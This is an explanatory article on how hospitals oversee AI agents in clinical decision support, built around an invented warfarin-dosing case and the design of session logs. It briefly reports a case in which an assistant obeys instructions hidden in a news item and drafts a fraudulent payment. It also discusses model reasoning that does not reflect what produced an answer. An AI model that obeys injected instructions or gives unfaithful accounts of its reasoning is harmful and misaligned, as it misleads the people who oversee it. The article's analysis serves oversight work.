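# Human oversight of AI agents in clinical decision support: what session logs can and cannot provide

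## Clinical AI agents, human oversight and session logs

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular patient's care. For decades it consisted mostly of alerts, such as a warning that appears when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. A clinical AI agent is an AI system that pursues a clinical task over several steps, using tools such as record search, order drafting or messaging. In some deployments, it acts without anyone approving the particular action. Hospitals and vendors often respond to safety concerns by having a clinician sign off and keeping a log of everything the agent did.

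The value of that answer depends on whether the clinician has the chart open and the power to refuse, or just clicks through a queue. It also depends on whether anyone reads the hospital's log, however complete it is.

### From alerts and risk scores to agents

The older systems take in data, produce one output and stop. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes rule-based systems, which apply if-then logic to a single type of data, and later machine-learning systems, which combine notes, images and laboratory results into a prediction or a risk score. The later systems are more accurate, but someone still has to read the score and decide what to do.

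In Dinc and Ardic's scheme, an agent adds planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning breaks a clinical goal into steps. Action carries them out by querying the record, retrieving a guideline or running a calculation. Reflection checks the results for missing data and contradictions, and memory keeps earlier decisions and outcomes available for later steps. The agent changes what it does next based on what it finds at each step.

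The definition of an agent is partly a matter of convention. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of four things. It could run in several steps with each result feeding the next, call on outside tools or databases as needed, keep track of the task between steps, or coordinate several modules with separate roles. They excluded systems that only make a prediction or answer a single question. Their test applies to the whole system, not the model inside it, so the same language model can simply answer a doctor's question in one product and be part of an agent in another.

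A session is one run of an agent on one task, from its trigger to its last action. The session log records the run's inputs, the data the agent read, the tools it called, what it produced and what people did in response.

Suppose a hospital's anticoagulation clinic uses an AI agent to help dose warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The right dose differs between patients and changes over time, so clinics adjust it using the INR (international normalised ratio), a measure of clotting time. For many patients the target is between 2 and 3. An INR below the target range raises the risk of a clot or stroke, and one above it raises the risk of bleeding. In this invented example, a session starts whenever a new INR result arrives. The agent reads the result, looks up recent doses and the medication list, and proposes a warfarin dose and a date for the next test. It then drafts the order in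 the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system, and messages the patient about what to take. The agent makes 120 proposals on a working day, and one pharmacist reviews them. Dinc and Ardic describe a more limited hypothetical agent for the same job, which watches INR trends, alerts staff, and needs human consent before any change of dose.

Suppose a patient's INR comes back at 3.6. An alert would flag the number, and a risk score would estimate the chance of a bleed. The agent finds that the patient has taken the same dose for six months with steady results and that the medication list shows no new drug. It proposes cutting the weekly dose by a tenth and repeating the test in two weeks, then drafts the order and the message. But two days ago an urgent-care clinic elsewhere started the patient on an interacting antibiotic, which the hospital's record does not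 show. Each step was reasonable given the data, yet the plan is wrong. A pharmacist who knew about the antibiotic would want the repeat test within days.

*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a transcription error, which in older software produced a flawed note but which an agent may now carry into a medication order before a clinician intervenes. Because later steps build on earlier ones, errors can also compound between human reviews.

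### What agents do in hospitals, and how far anyone has tested them

Much of the current work is administrative or close to it. The 29 agents in Xu, Ko and Kvedar's evidence map include systems that match incoming faxes to charts, draft visit notes, phone patients, book appointments, answer billing questions and process requests for insurers' approval. A smaller group works on diagnosis, imaging or treatment. The big record vendors are moving toward direct patient care. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that offers voice search of the record, patient summaries and bedside charting. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that Epic, Oracle Health's competitor, is exploring agents for these visits.

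*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes large-scale live use of a language-model assistant that a European university hospital built into its Epic record system. The hospital tried the assistant with 28 physicians for a month, then opened it to the whole hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documentation. This shows that clinicians will use such a tool when it is built into the record system, but it is not evidence about agents that place orders.

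For those, prospective evidence (from studies that follow a system forward in real care) is thin. Xu and colleagues graded each agent in their map on four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence required | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | Early observation, simulation or bench testing | 9 |
| E2 | Prospective, non-randomised study of effects in clinical workflow | 0 |
| E3 | Randomised or quasi-experimental study of outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

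Even among the nine, three E1 ratings rest on vendor or press material. The search behind the map ended in October 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, but other reviews found much the same. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) cites a review by Gorenshtein and colleagues of 20 peer-reviewed studies of clinical agents, of which 65 per cent used synthetic or curated data and none was a multi-centre prospective trial. It also cites a review by Collaco and colleagues in which only one of seven studies had reached real patients. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review of agents that explain their outputs, found nine studies, none of which included a prospective clinical deployment. In November 2026, *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) still described prospective evaluation in routine practice as relatively limited.

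A hospital that deploys an agent under these conditions cannot cite trial evidence that the agent is safe. It has to rely on its own oversight to find the errors a trial would have found, while the agent is already being used in its patients' care.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected agents to reduce routine paperwork but to add monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for the actions they delegated to an agent. The participants were volunteers and were mostly describing a way of working they had not yet experienced, so the study is better evidence of what worries clinicians than of how agents affect their workload.

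### Who oversees an agent

The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* define human oversight as a process in which a qualified individual or a defined group oversees AI systems. This definition is nearly circular. The useful content is the person's position relative to the action.

With a human in the loop, each action the agent proposes waits at an approval step until a person accepts, changes or refuses it. For example, a pharmacist might have to release every warfarin order. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in, as when small dose changes go through without approval while the pharmacist watches a running list of them. A hospital can use both arrangements for one agent, depending on how much autonomy it grants for each kind of action.

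The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The idea comes from engineering. AMIA calls the phrase "human in the loop" "widely endorsed but poorly defined". If oversight is, as Ardic says, a safeguard for deployment and not a capability of the agent, a hospital cannot buy it with the software.

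In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. They name four conditions, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises: clinicians need knowledge of the tool, enough time to check its output, the authority to disagree with it, and a practical way to intervene.

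In the warfarin clinic, the pharmacist's knowledge must include the fact that the agent has access only to the hospital's own medication list and will miss an antibiotic prescribed elsewhere. The time available for 120 proposals in an eight-hour day is four minutes each, if the pharmacist does nothing else and takes no breaks. Authority means that the pharmacist can refuse a dose without asking a manager, and that nobody counts the refusals as lost productivity. Practical ability means having a control that holds the order, and a phone number for the patient in case the message has already been sent.

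Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A pharmacist who has a free afternoon and full authority, but does not know about the gap in the medication list, will approve the plan for the patient with an INR of 3.6 without misgivings. The commentary presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it does not measure how many errors people catch when all four conditions hold. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may well persist under good working conditions.

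The pharmacist also doesn't control most of these conditions, because other people set the staffing, chose the product and designed the screen. Van de Sande and his co-authors therefore want hospitals to build the conditions in at every stage from procurement to decommissioning, rather than rely on individual vigilance. AMIA reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the single "loop" into four, a scheme that draws on a 2026 article in *NEJM AI*.

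| Loop | What people do there, according to AMIA | In the invented warfarin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to design the tool and refine it through feedback | Pharmacists ask for a warning that outside prescriptions may be missing |
| Clinical | Someone starts the tool, someone reads the output, and clinicians accept, modify or override it | The pharmacist releases, changes or refuses each order |
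| Governance | An institution decides what to deploy where, who approves it, on what evidence and with what trade-offs | A committee decides whether the agent may message patients at all |
| Learning | Named people monitor performance, detect drift, manage updates and answer for changes to the model | A safety team compares out-of-range INR results before and after an update |

Only the clinical loop includes the pharmacist's screen. The pharmacist might catch the missing antibiotic for one patient by asking the right question on the phone. Noticing that the same thing happened to eleven patients this quarter requires the learning loop, and deciding to keep the agent off until the hospital can import outside prescriptions requires the governance loop.

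*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the governance of medical AI among central bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, the local hospital, and the provider in the room, and finds that much of it falls to the provider. The learning loop also cannot rely on busy clinicians to report problems unprompted. At the hospital Yuksel studied, users gave less feedback once the assistant moved from the pilot into routine use, and Yuksel concluded that voluntary reports need to be supplemented with automated monitoring.

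### Meaningful human control

Philosophers discussed a more general form of this problem in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its results were good, but a husky in snow would have fooled it. A dosing agent that cut doses for the right patients only because of which ward had sent the blood sample would fail in the same way. Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly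 hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the system's limits but assume that the users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody satisfies the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing calls for people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards.

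Tracking can be hard to judge because reasons do not always favour a single best action, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. For a frail patient who falls often and has also had a stroke, there are good reasons both for more anticoagulation and for less, and two careful clinicians may choose differently. An overseer then has no single right dose to compare with the agent's, but can check whether the agent took account of the falls and the stroke, and whether someone with the authority to choose made the choice.

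### Seeing an action and being able to change it

The ability to observe what an agent does is separate from the ability to change it, and a session log provides only the first. Three days after the INR of 3.6, a reviewer can use the log to see which result the agent read, that the medication list it received lacked the antibiotic, what dose it proposed and who accepted that dose. This may help the clinic find other patients with the same gap in their records, but it cannot undo the effect of the tablets this patient has already taken.

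The opposite case is an IT manager who can switch the agent off for the whole clinic but cannot see individual sessions, and so has no way of telling when it should be switched off.

An intervention is a human act that stops, changes or reverses an agent's action, or suspends the agent. Whether a person can intervene depends heavily on timing. A pharmacist reviewing a draft order can still change or refuse it. If the agent sends messages on its own, the pharmacist may see a message within a second of its being sent, but by then can only phone the patient, who may not answer before the evening dose.

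Kozlovski uses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 to argue that naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The responsible person also needs the right training, and the system has to make it technically feasible for that person to act. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, similarly calls for overseers with both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. If the warfarin clinic's screen shows every outgoing message but gives the pharmacist no way to hold one, the pharmacist can only observe, even if the clinic's policy describes the pharmacist as a human on the loop.

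## Building a session log that a reviewer can use

A reviewer can find out how the plan for the patient with an INR of 3.6 went wrong only if the session log is detailed enough. Auditability means that someone entitled to check an agent's actions can reconstruct them.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Under this principle, the agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and rejected plans. The hospital deploying the agent has to configure the logging for its own setting, protect it from tampering and use it for alerts. Where several agents work together,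 whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs coherent. The principle is based on company practice and government frameworks, not on trials of whether reviewers with such logs find more errors.

### What to record

A good test for each entry is whether a reviewer could repeat the step from it. For the warfarin agent, the log needs:

- The trigger, such as the arrival of a particular INR result, with its identifier and time. Otherwise nobody can tell a slow session from a result that sat unread.
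- The versions of the model, the prompt and the dosing rules. If a fault turns up in one version of the prompt, the clinic has to find every dose that version produced.
- The chart data the agent read, as they stood at that moment. If a nurse adds the antibiotic to the medication list the next day, a reviewer who looks only at the current chart will conclude that the agent ignored it.
- Each tool call with its parameters and its result. "No antibiotic found" means one thing after a search of every pharmacy in the region and another after a search of the hospital's own prescriptions.
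- The options the agent rejected, and any rule that ruled them out.
- The output as the screen displayed it, including what the pharmacist had to click to see.
- What the pharmacist then did: accepted, changed or refused the proposal, when, and after opening which parts of the chart.

*The Missing Layer*, by Kumar and Jha (2026), proposes that whenever software allows or blocks an agent's action, the log should identify the version of the rules, the clause that applied and the authority responsible for it. In their worked example, a dosing adviser must check allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything, under rules that a clinical safety committee owns. With such an entry, a reviewer can tell whether the check failed, the rule was wrong, or the rule worked properly on incomplete data, each of which needs a different fix. Kumar and Jha also describe an invented case in which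 an assistant at a financial firm obeys instructions hidden in a news item and drafts a fraudulent payment recommendation. The logs showed the assistant's whole chain of reasoning, but nobody had written a rule against what it did, and the money had gone before the daily review.

### Decision2Care and the rejected options

Rejected options are the hardest item on the list to obtain from a language-model agent. The agent may mention alternatives in its written reasoning, but that text can leave out what drove the choice. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different approach. Its agent for emergency and intensive care, Decision2Care, makes decisions without generating text.

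At each step, a decision model receives the current clinical state *s* and a question *q* with a fixed list of options, and it returns a probability for each option:

*p*ₖ = P(option *k* | *s*, *q*), with all the *p*ₖ adding up to 1.

For a yes/no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, the model gives a single probability. A separate program then applies fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability is at least 0.5. The log records the question, the clinical state, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can see which action ranked second and how close it was, and can ask the model the same question again using the saved state.

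One of the team's cases was a patient whose gallbladder had recently been removed. From the history alone, the agent still gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89 and a clot in the lung 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. The researchers got these figures by querying the saved states after the run, which they could not have done with only a log of actions. Drug orders also leave a record of how the agent's choices changed. For a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose a combination containing ceftriaxone and then one containing cefazolin, but the allergy check flagged both, and the agent moved to a third that passed.

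The team tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It named the recorded diagnosis in 86.5 per cent of cases. The comparison system, a language-model agent, scored 86.1, 89.9 or 91.7 per cent depending on the model it used. But Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 seconds for the language-model agent. That speed makes it practical to remove one result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changes. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme results from the pancreatitis cases that had them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of evidence from those cases made no difference.

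The agent also reports its confidence in its final diagnosis. At the chosen threshold, it flagged some cases for a clinician and kept 269, of which it diagnosed 265 correctly. Bao and colleagues traced each of the four errors to a single imaging report, after which the agent's confidence jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. In one case, the report described findings as "compatible with" an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent took the phrase as the diagnosis. With the imaging report removed from each case, the agent diagnosed three of the four correctly.

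This is about the best record of an agent's choices currently available, though the study was retrospective and nobody has yet tested whether it helps clinicians review cases better. The decision model doesn't return identical answers to repeated requests, so resubmitting an old question gives a close check rather than an exact replay. This check also requires the hospital to keep the old model version available.

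The agent can also choose only from the options on its list. A warfarin agent built this way could log the probabilities of "repeat the test in three days" and "repeat the test in two weeks", but it could choose "phone the patient and ask about new medicines" only if someone had put that on the list.

### Joining three records

No single system in a hospital produces the whole session log. The material sits in three places.

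| Record | What it holds for a warfarin session | What a reviewer cannot learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| EHR audit log | Which account opened the chart and signed the order, and when | What the agent did between opening the chart and drafting the order |
| Agent's trace | Model calls, tool calls, parameters, results and options | What the pharmacist saw and did |
| Record of human decisions | Acceptances, changes, refusals and reasons | Which data lay behind the proposal |

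A session identifier links the three records. The agent creates it at the trigger and passes it with every tool call, so that all three systems log it. Without it, the reviewer has to match entries by time, which is unreliable in a clinic with 120 sessions a day. The records often come from different vendors, so the hospital has to demand the identifier and the right to export the trace before it signs the contract.

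Existing standards cover parts of this. FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health records, includes a format called AuditEvent for the first record. An AuditEvent records who read or changed which data, when, and with what outcome. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, derived it from audit formats already used for medical imaging and record security. The current FHIR version is 5.0.0, and in the ballot for version 6, HL7 marks AuditEvent as normative, meaning stable enough for later versions to stay compatible with it. HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026) adapts AuditEvent to runs of AI systems, but it was an early draft in June.

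A second FHIR format, Provenance, describes where a piece of data came from. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* specifies how to use it for AI. The guide requires a short label on any record that AI has influenced, but the label doesn't show which AI was used, how much it contributed or whether a clinician checked the result. Provenance can record these details, including the system's version, the prompt, the data the system received and the person who verified the output. But the guide makes Provenance optional, so a hospital that wants it has to require it. The guide was still a working build of version 1.0.0, not an authorised publication.

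Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the notes of an August meeting with the guide's authors, describes software in live use at two German practices with about ten doctors. The software turns dictation into suggested entries, a doctor approves them, and the system saves each with its Provenance. The guide is partly meant to let a hospital find all the data that a faulty model or prompt has affected. But it gives no guidance yet on chains of AI steps, and an agent's session is usually such a chain. The German developer handles this by giving each step its own record.

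Provenance can also miss refusals. It attaches to data in the chart, so if the pharmacist refuses a draft and the system deletes it, the provenance record has nothing to attach to. The clinic then loses its best evidence of where the agent goes wrong. The clinic should keep refused drafts or log refusals separately.

The closest thing to a common format for the agent's trace comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as a series of timed operations. It defines names for steps such as invoking an agent, planning and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still lists these names as "Development", and Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for making them stable. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field for the AI provider, so a search for the old name misses every session recorded under the new one.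 A hospital can use the conventions if it stores the version number with each trace.

General standards on AI logging are at a late stage of drafting. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, had gone out for comment. The German standards body DIN now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), with the European version still a final draft. *prEN 18229-1* is due to be published in May 2027 and applies to all sectors, so hospitals will still have to decide what a log of a drug order should contain.

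### Whose name is on the action

Letting an agent work under the login of the clinician it assists is the quickest way to give it access to charts, but it ruins the EHR audit log for a reviewer. The log lists every chart the agent opens under the pharmacist's name, along with those the pharmacist opened, and shows the pharmacist as both author and approver of each order. The agent also gets all the permissions of the pharmacist's role, most of which are unrelated to warfarin. Software that flags staff for opening unusual numbers of charts will either raise constant alarms about the pharmacist or adapt to the volume and stop flagging it.

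This seems to be common. The security company Imprivata commissioned a survey of 250 US health care leaders and published it in September 2026. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of their organisations run agents under "delegated clinical identity", 46 per cent mix this with service accounts (accounts that belong to software) and 16 per cent use only service accounts.

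Imprivata sells identity systems, and Brinsa notes that the company's report gives no response rate, recruitment method or questionnaire. Delegated identity may also cover more than borrowed logins, because a system can pass a clinician's authority to an agent and still record the agent under the agent's own name. The survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is widespread, but not a precise measure of how common it is.

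In the same survey, 72 per cent said their organisation deploys AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, gives the same figure but omits "at least occasionally", which makes the finding sound worse than it is. Still, an agent that the IT department doesn't know about won't have a session log that meets any specification.

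Bengio and colleagues describe the alternative, which they take from the OpenID Foundation, a developer of login standards. The agent acts "on behalf of" a user instead of as the user. It presents its own identity and proof of what the user has allowed it to do, and the permission is narrow and expires. In *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026) propose a similar approach for clinical records, linking every access to a defined purpose, an identifiable non-human identity and a responsible person or organisation.

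Their example is an agent that coordinates care after hospital discharge. It is allowed to read appointments, referrals and pending test results. If it opens unrelated records, the hospital should investigate, as it would if a member of staff did so. They suggest checking this in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test settings that EU countries must set up, but report no trial of it.

The purpose entry is the most useful of the three and the easiest to get wrong. If the agent fills it in, "dose review" will appear beside every access, including those unrelated to a dose. The hospital has to set the purpose based on the trigger, define which parts of the chart that purpose covers, and end the permission when the task ends. Brinsa reports that in 2024 an AI note-taker joined a virtual meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier.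 It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there.

### Keeping the log intact

After a patient comes to harm, the hospital, the vendor and the clinician may each have reason to want the log changed. The first protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. Anyone who needs to correct an entry adds a new one that refers to the old one.

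Hash chaining makes it possible to detect a change if someone gets around the storage rules. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string. Each line's hash includes the hash of the line before:

```
h1  = SHA256(start value + line 1)
h2  = SHA256(h1 + line 2)
...
h10 = SHA256(h9 + line 10)
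```

Suppose someone edits line 5 so that the agent appears to have searched all pharmacies, not just the hospital's own prescriptions. Line 5 no longer matches h5. Recalculating h5 breaks the match with h6, and so on to the end. A person with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash somewhere its own administrators cannot alter it, such as an outside timestamping service. Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from IBM, AGENTSAFE, that would record every agent action in a chain of this kind. Hash chains and outside timestamps cannot detect entries that were false when the software wrote them, or entries it never wrote.

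### Storage, privacy and access

Storage is the smallest cost of logging a text-based agent. If the log of a warfarin session, with full copies of everything the agent read, takes 200 kilobytes, 120 sessions a day over 250 working days take 6 gigabytes a year. Images or recorded phone calls would take far more.

Privacy is harder, because a log that holds what the agent read is a second copy of the chart. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default because they are sensitive, although a reviewer usually needs them to find out why an answer was bad. A hospital that installs such a tool with its default settings will get timings and usage figures but no clinical content. To record that content, it has to switch on content capture and send the content to storage it controls.

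The log can hold less patient data if it stores a pointer to each chart entry, with the entry's version number, instead of a copy. This works only if the EHR keeps old versions and can return them years later. Otherwise, the log needs the copy. In either case, the hospital can store clinical content outside the chain and include only its hash in the chain. If the agent opens the wrong patient's chart, staff can then delete what it copied without breaking the chain.

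Access should depend on the task. The clinic's reviewers need whole sessions, while the vendor's engineers can do much of their work without patients' names. The log also shows how quickly each pharmacist worked, and if managers use it to rank staff by speed, pharmacists lose some of the time and authority they need for oversight. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs become a target for attackers, so logs need their own protection, and the hospital should record who reads them.

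Patients may be the most neglected readers of session logs. Bengio and colleagues mention an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, a plain list that lets users check what an agent did for them without approving each step. A patient on warfarin who read "we checked only medicines prescribed at this hospital" might reply that an urgent-care clinic had just prescribed an antibiotic.

### One dose change, logged twice

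The table gives two invented logs of the session that began with the INR of 3.6. Line 7 includes probabilities on the assumption that the agent scores a list of options, as Decision2Care does.

| Line | Time | Usable log | Poor log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Trigger: INR 3.6, result R-8841, sample time 08:20 | Task started |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | Agent warfarin-01; purpose: dose review; responsible: pharmacist A. Reyes; model 4.2, prompt 14, dosing rules 6 | User: areyes |
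| 3 | 09:14:03 | Read INR results, last 6 months: seven results, all between 2.1 and 2.9 | Chart opened |
| 4 | 09:14:04 | Read warfarin doses, last 6 months: 5 mg daily throughout | Chart opened |
| 5 | 09:14:05 | Read medication list, version 31; source: this hospital only; result: warfarin, ramipril, bisoprolol | Chart opened |
| 6 | 09:14:06 | Interaction check, rules 6, clause 3, on the list in line 5: no match | Safety checks passed |
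| 7 | 09:14:08 | Options: 4.5 mg daily, retest in 2 weeks (0.64); same dose, retest in 1 week (0.21); omit one dose, retest in 5 days (0.15) | Recommendation generated |
| 8 | 09:14:09 | Draft order D-5517. Screen text: "INR 3.6, no interacting drugs. Suggest 4.5 mg daily, repeat INR in 2 weeks." Medication list closed by default | Order drafted |
| 9 | 09:41:30 | A. Reyes accepted without changes, 22 seconds after opening the proposal; did not open the medication list | Approved |
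| 10 | 09:41:32 | Order active; message M-3302 to patient, full text in store, delivery receipt 09:41:35 | Completed successfully |

With the usable log, a reviewer who has learned about the antibiotic can find the fault in a few minutes. The agent searched one hospital's prescriptions (line 5), and the interaction check worked correctly on that list (line 6). The screen then displayed "no match on this list" as "no interacting drugs" (line 8), so the pharmacist had no sign that anything might be missing. The clinic can correct the sentence, then search for every session in which prompt 14 displayed it and phone the patients involved.

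Every line of the poor log is true, but the reviewer can't tell from it which data the agent used, what "safety checks" covered, or whether the agent or the pharmacist opened the chart. Because the log has no version numbers, the clinic can't use it to search for other patients affected by the same problem. The pharmacist is the only person identified in the log and is therefore likely to get the blame.

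## What a session log can and cannot show

A reviewer can use the usable log of the dose change to establish what the agent read, proposed and displayed, what the pharmacist clicked, and which order went out. The log also shows the sequence of these events and which versions were in use. Memory is much less reliable on all of this. If the pharmacist recalls a week later that the screen carried a warning about outside prescriptions, the reviewer can confirm or refute that by checking the stored screen text.

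The log also covers every session, while incident reports cover only those in which somebody noticed a problem. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* makes this point about EHR audit logs, which software collects automatically. But clinicians and researchers still have to interpret the entries and check their conclusions against what staff do. The best check is a time and motion study, in which an observer follows staff and times their work.

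### Comparing advice with what clinicians did

If a hospital stores both the advice and the clinician's response, it can measure how often bad advice ends up in the final notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, did this for an assistant built into the record system of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. They also found a benefit in 118 encounters, where a risk in the clinician's first version of the note was gone by the final version. The panel could not have counted the harmful recommendations or the removed risks from the final notes alone.

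The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 encounters, or 62 per cent. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the clinicians read the advice and disagreed, had already written what it recommended, or never looked at it. A harmful recommendation in a note also doesn't mean that the patient received the treatment.

### Clicks and reading

Line 9 of the usable log shows that the pharmacist, A. Reyes, accepted the proposal 22 seconds after opening it. Reyes may have spent those seconds reading the proposal, or answering a colleague's question while it was open. A very short time can rule out careful reading, but a long one doesn't show that the pharmacist read anything.

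EHR audit logs can overestimate some uses of physicians' time and underestimate others. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* warns that the logs may overestimate the time physicians spend on the record in the examination room, because time spent examining or talking to a patient between two clicks can count as record time. According to *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, the logs tend to underestimate the time emergency physicians spend on a patient, because physicians may be treating the patient without using the record. The logs also can't measure time on the emergency department's trackboard, a screen for following results across many patients, although it is the second-largest use of record time in a shift.

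Understanding is even harder to infer. If Reyes had opened the medication list, the log would record the click, but Reyes might still have assumed that the list included prescriptions from other clinics. To find out, someone has to ask the pharmacists what they think the list covers or test which mistakes they catch.

### Work outside the logged system

Suppose instead that Reyes had phoned the patient from a desk phone, learned about the antibiotic and arranged a blood test for Thursday, then accepted the agent's proposal to clear the queue. Unless Reyes typed a note, the log would look the same as after a careless approval.

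The scoping review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 22 articles reporting that the logs miss clinical activity outside the record system. Fifteen articles reported that researchers need other methods, such as interviews, to understand the context and motivation of the work, and 13 reported that logs may lack the detail to follow complex workflows.

The order of events can also mislead. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* traced what primary care physicians did after they opened alerts about recently discharged patients. An action soon after an alert does not prove that the alert caused it, since the physician may have been about to do it anyway. The study also had difficulty recovering the chart as it had stood at the time. It warns that some sites delete log data after a limited period, so a hospital that learns of a harm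 two years later may no longer have the log.

### What would have happened without the agent

If pharmacists accept 95 per cent of the agent's doses, the log is the same whether they are following the agent or would have chosen those doses anyway.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics, to use a tool or not. Its expert panel reviewed 1,000 AI outputs with a red alert, which meant the AI had judged something in the documented care to be wrong or harmful. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these encounters and partly in 57.3 per cent. From those records alone, a hospital might conclude that the tool had changed about three-quarters of the decisions.

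But the trial also had a comparison group, and it found no evidence of a difference between the two groups in correct antibiotic use, incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The estimates are imprecise. For correct antibiotic use, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55, where 1 means no difference), so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible. The adherence figures also come only from encounters with red alerts, while the prescribing results are for particular conditions. Still, a high rate of agreement with the advice is weak evidence that the advice changed anyone's care.

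The warfarin clinic could get some of this information with little extra work. For a sample of sessions, the pharmacist could write down a dose before seeing the agent's. If the hospital runs several clinics, it could also introduce the agent in them on different dates and compare their INR results.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

Written reasoning is the text a model produces to set out its steps before or beside its answer. For the INR of 3.6, it might read, "The result is above range, doses have been stable and there are no interacting drugs, so a small reduction is appropriate." This part of the log looks most like an explanation, and a reviewer may be tempted to treat it as one.

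A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as its answer, and the reasoning may not mention what influenced the answer. Something in the input can lead the model to favour a dose, and the model can then write a credible clinical argument for that dose. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It argues that faithfulness needs its own score because an answer can be correct and complete even if the stated reasoning did not produce it.

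*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026) tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. The paper compares this to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but not because of anything in the particular case. So a reviewer can't take a good outcome as a sign that the explanation is sound.

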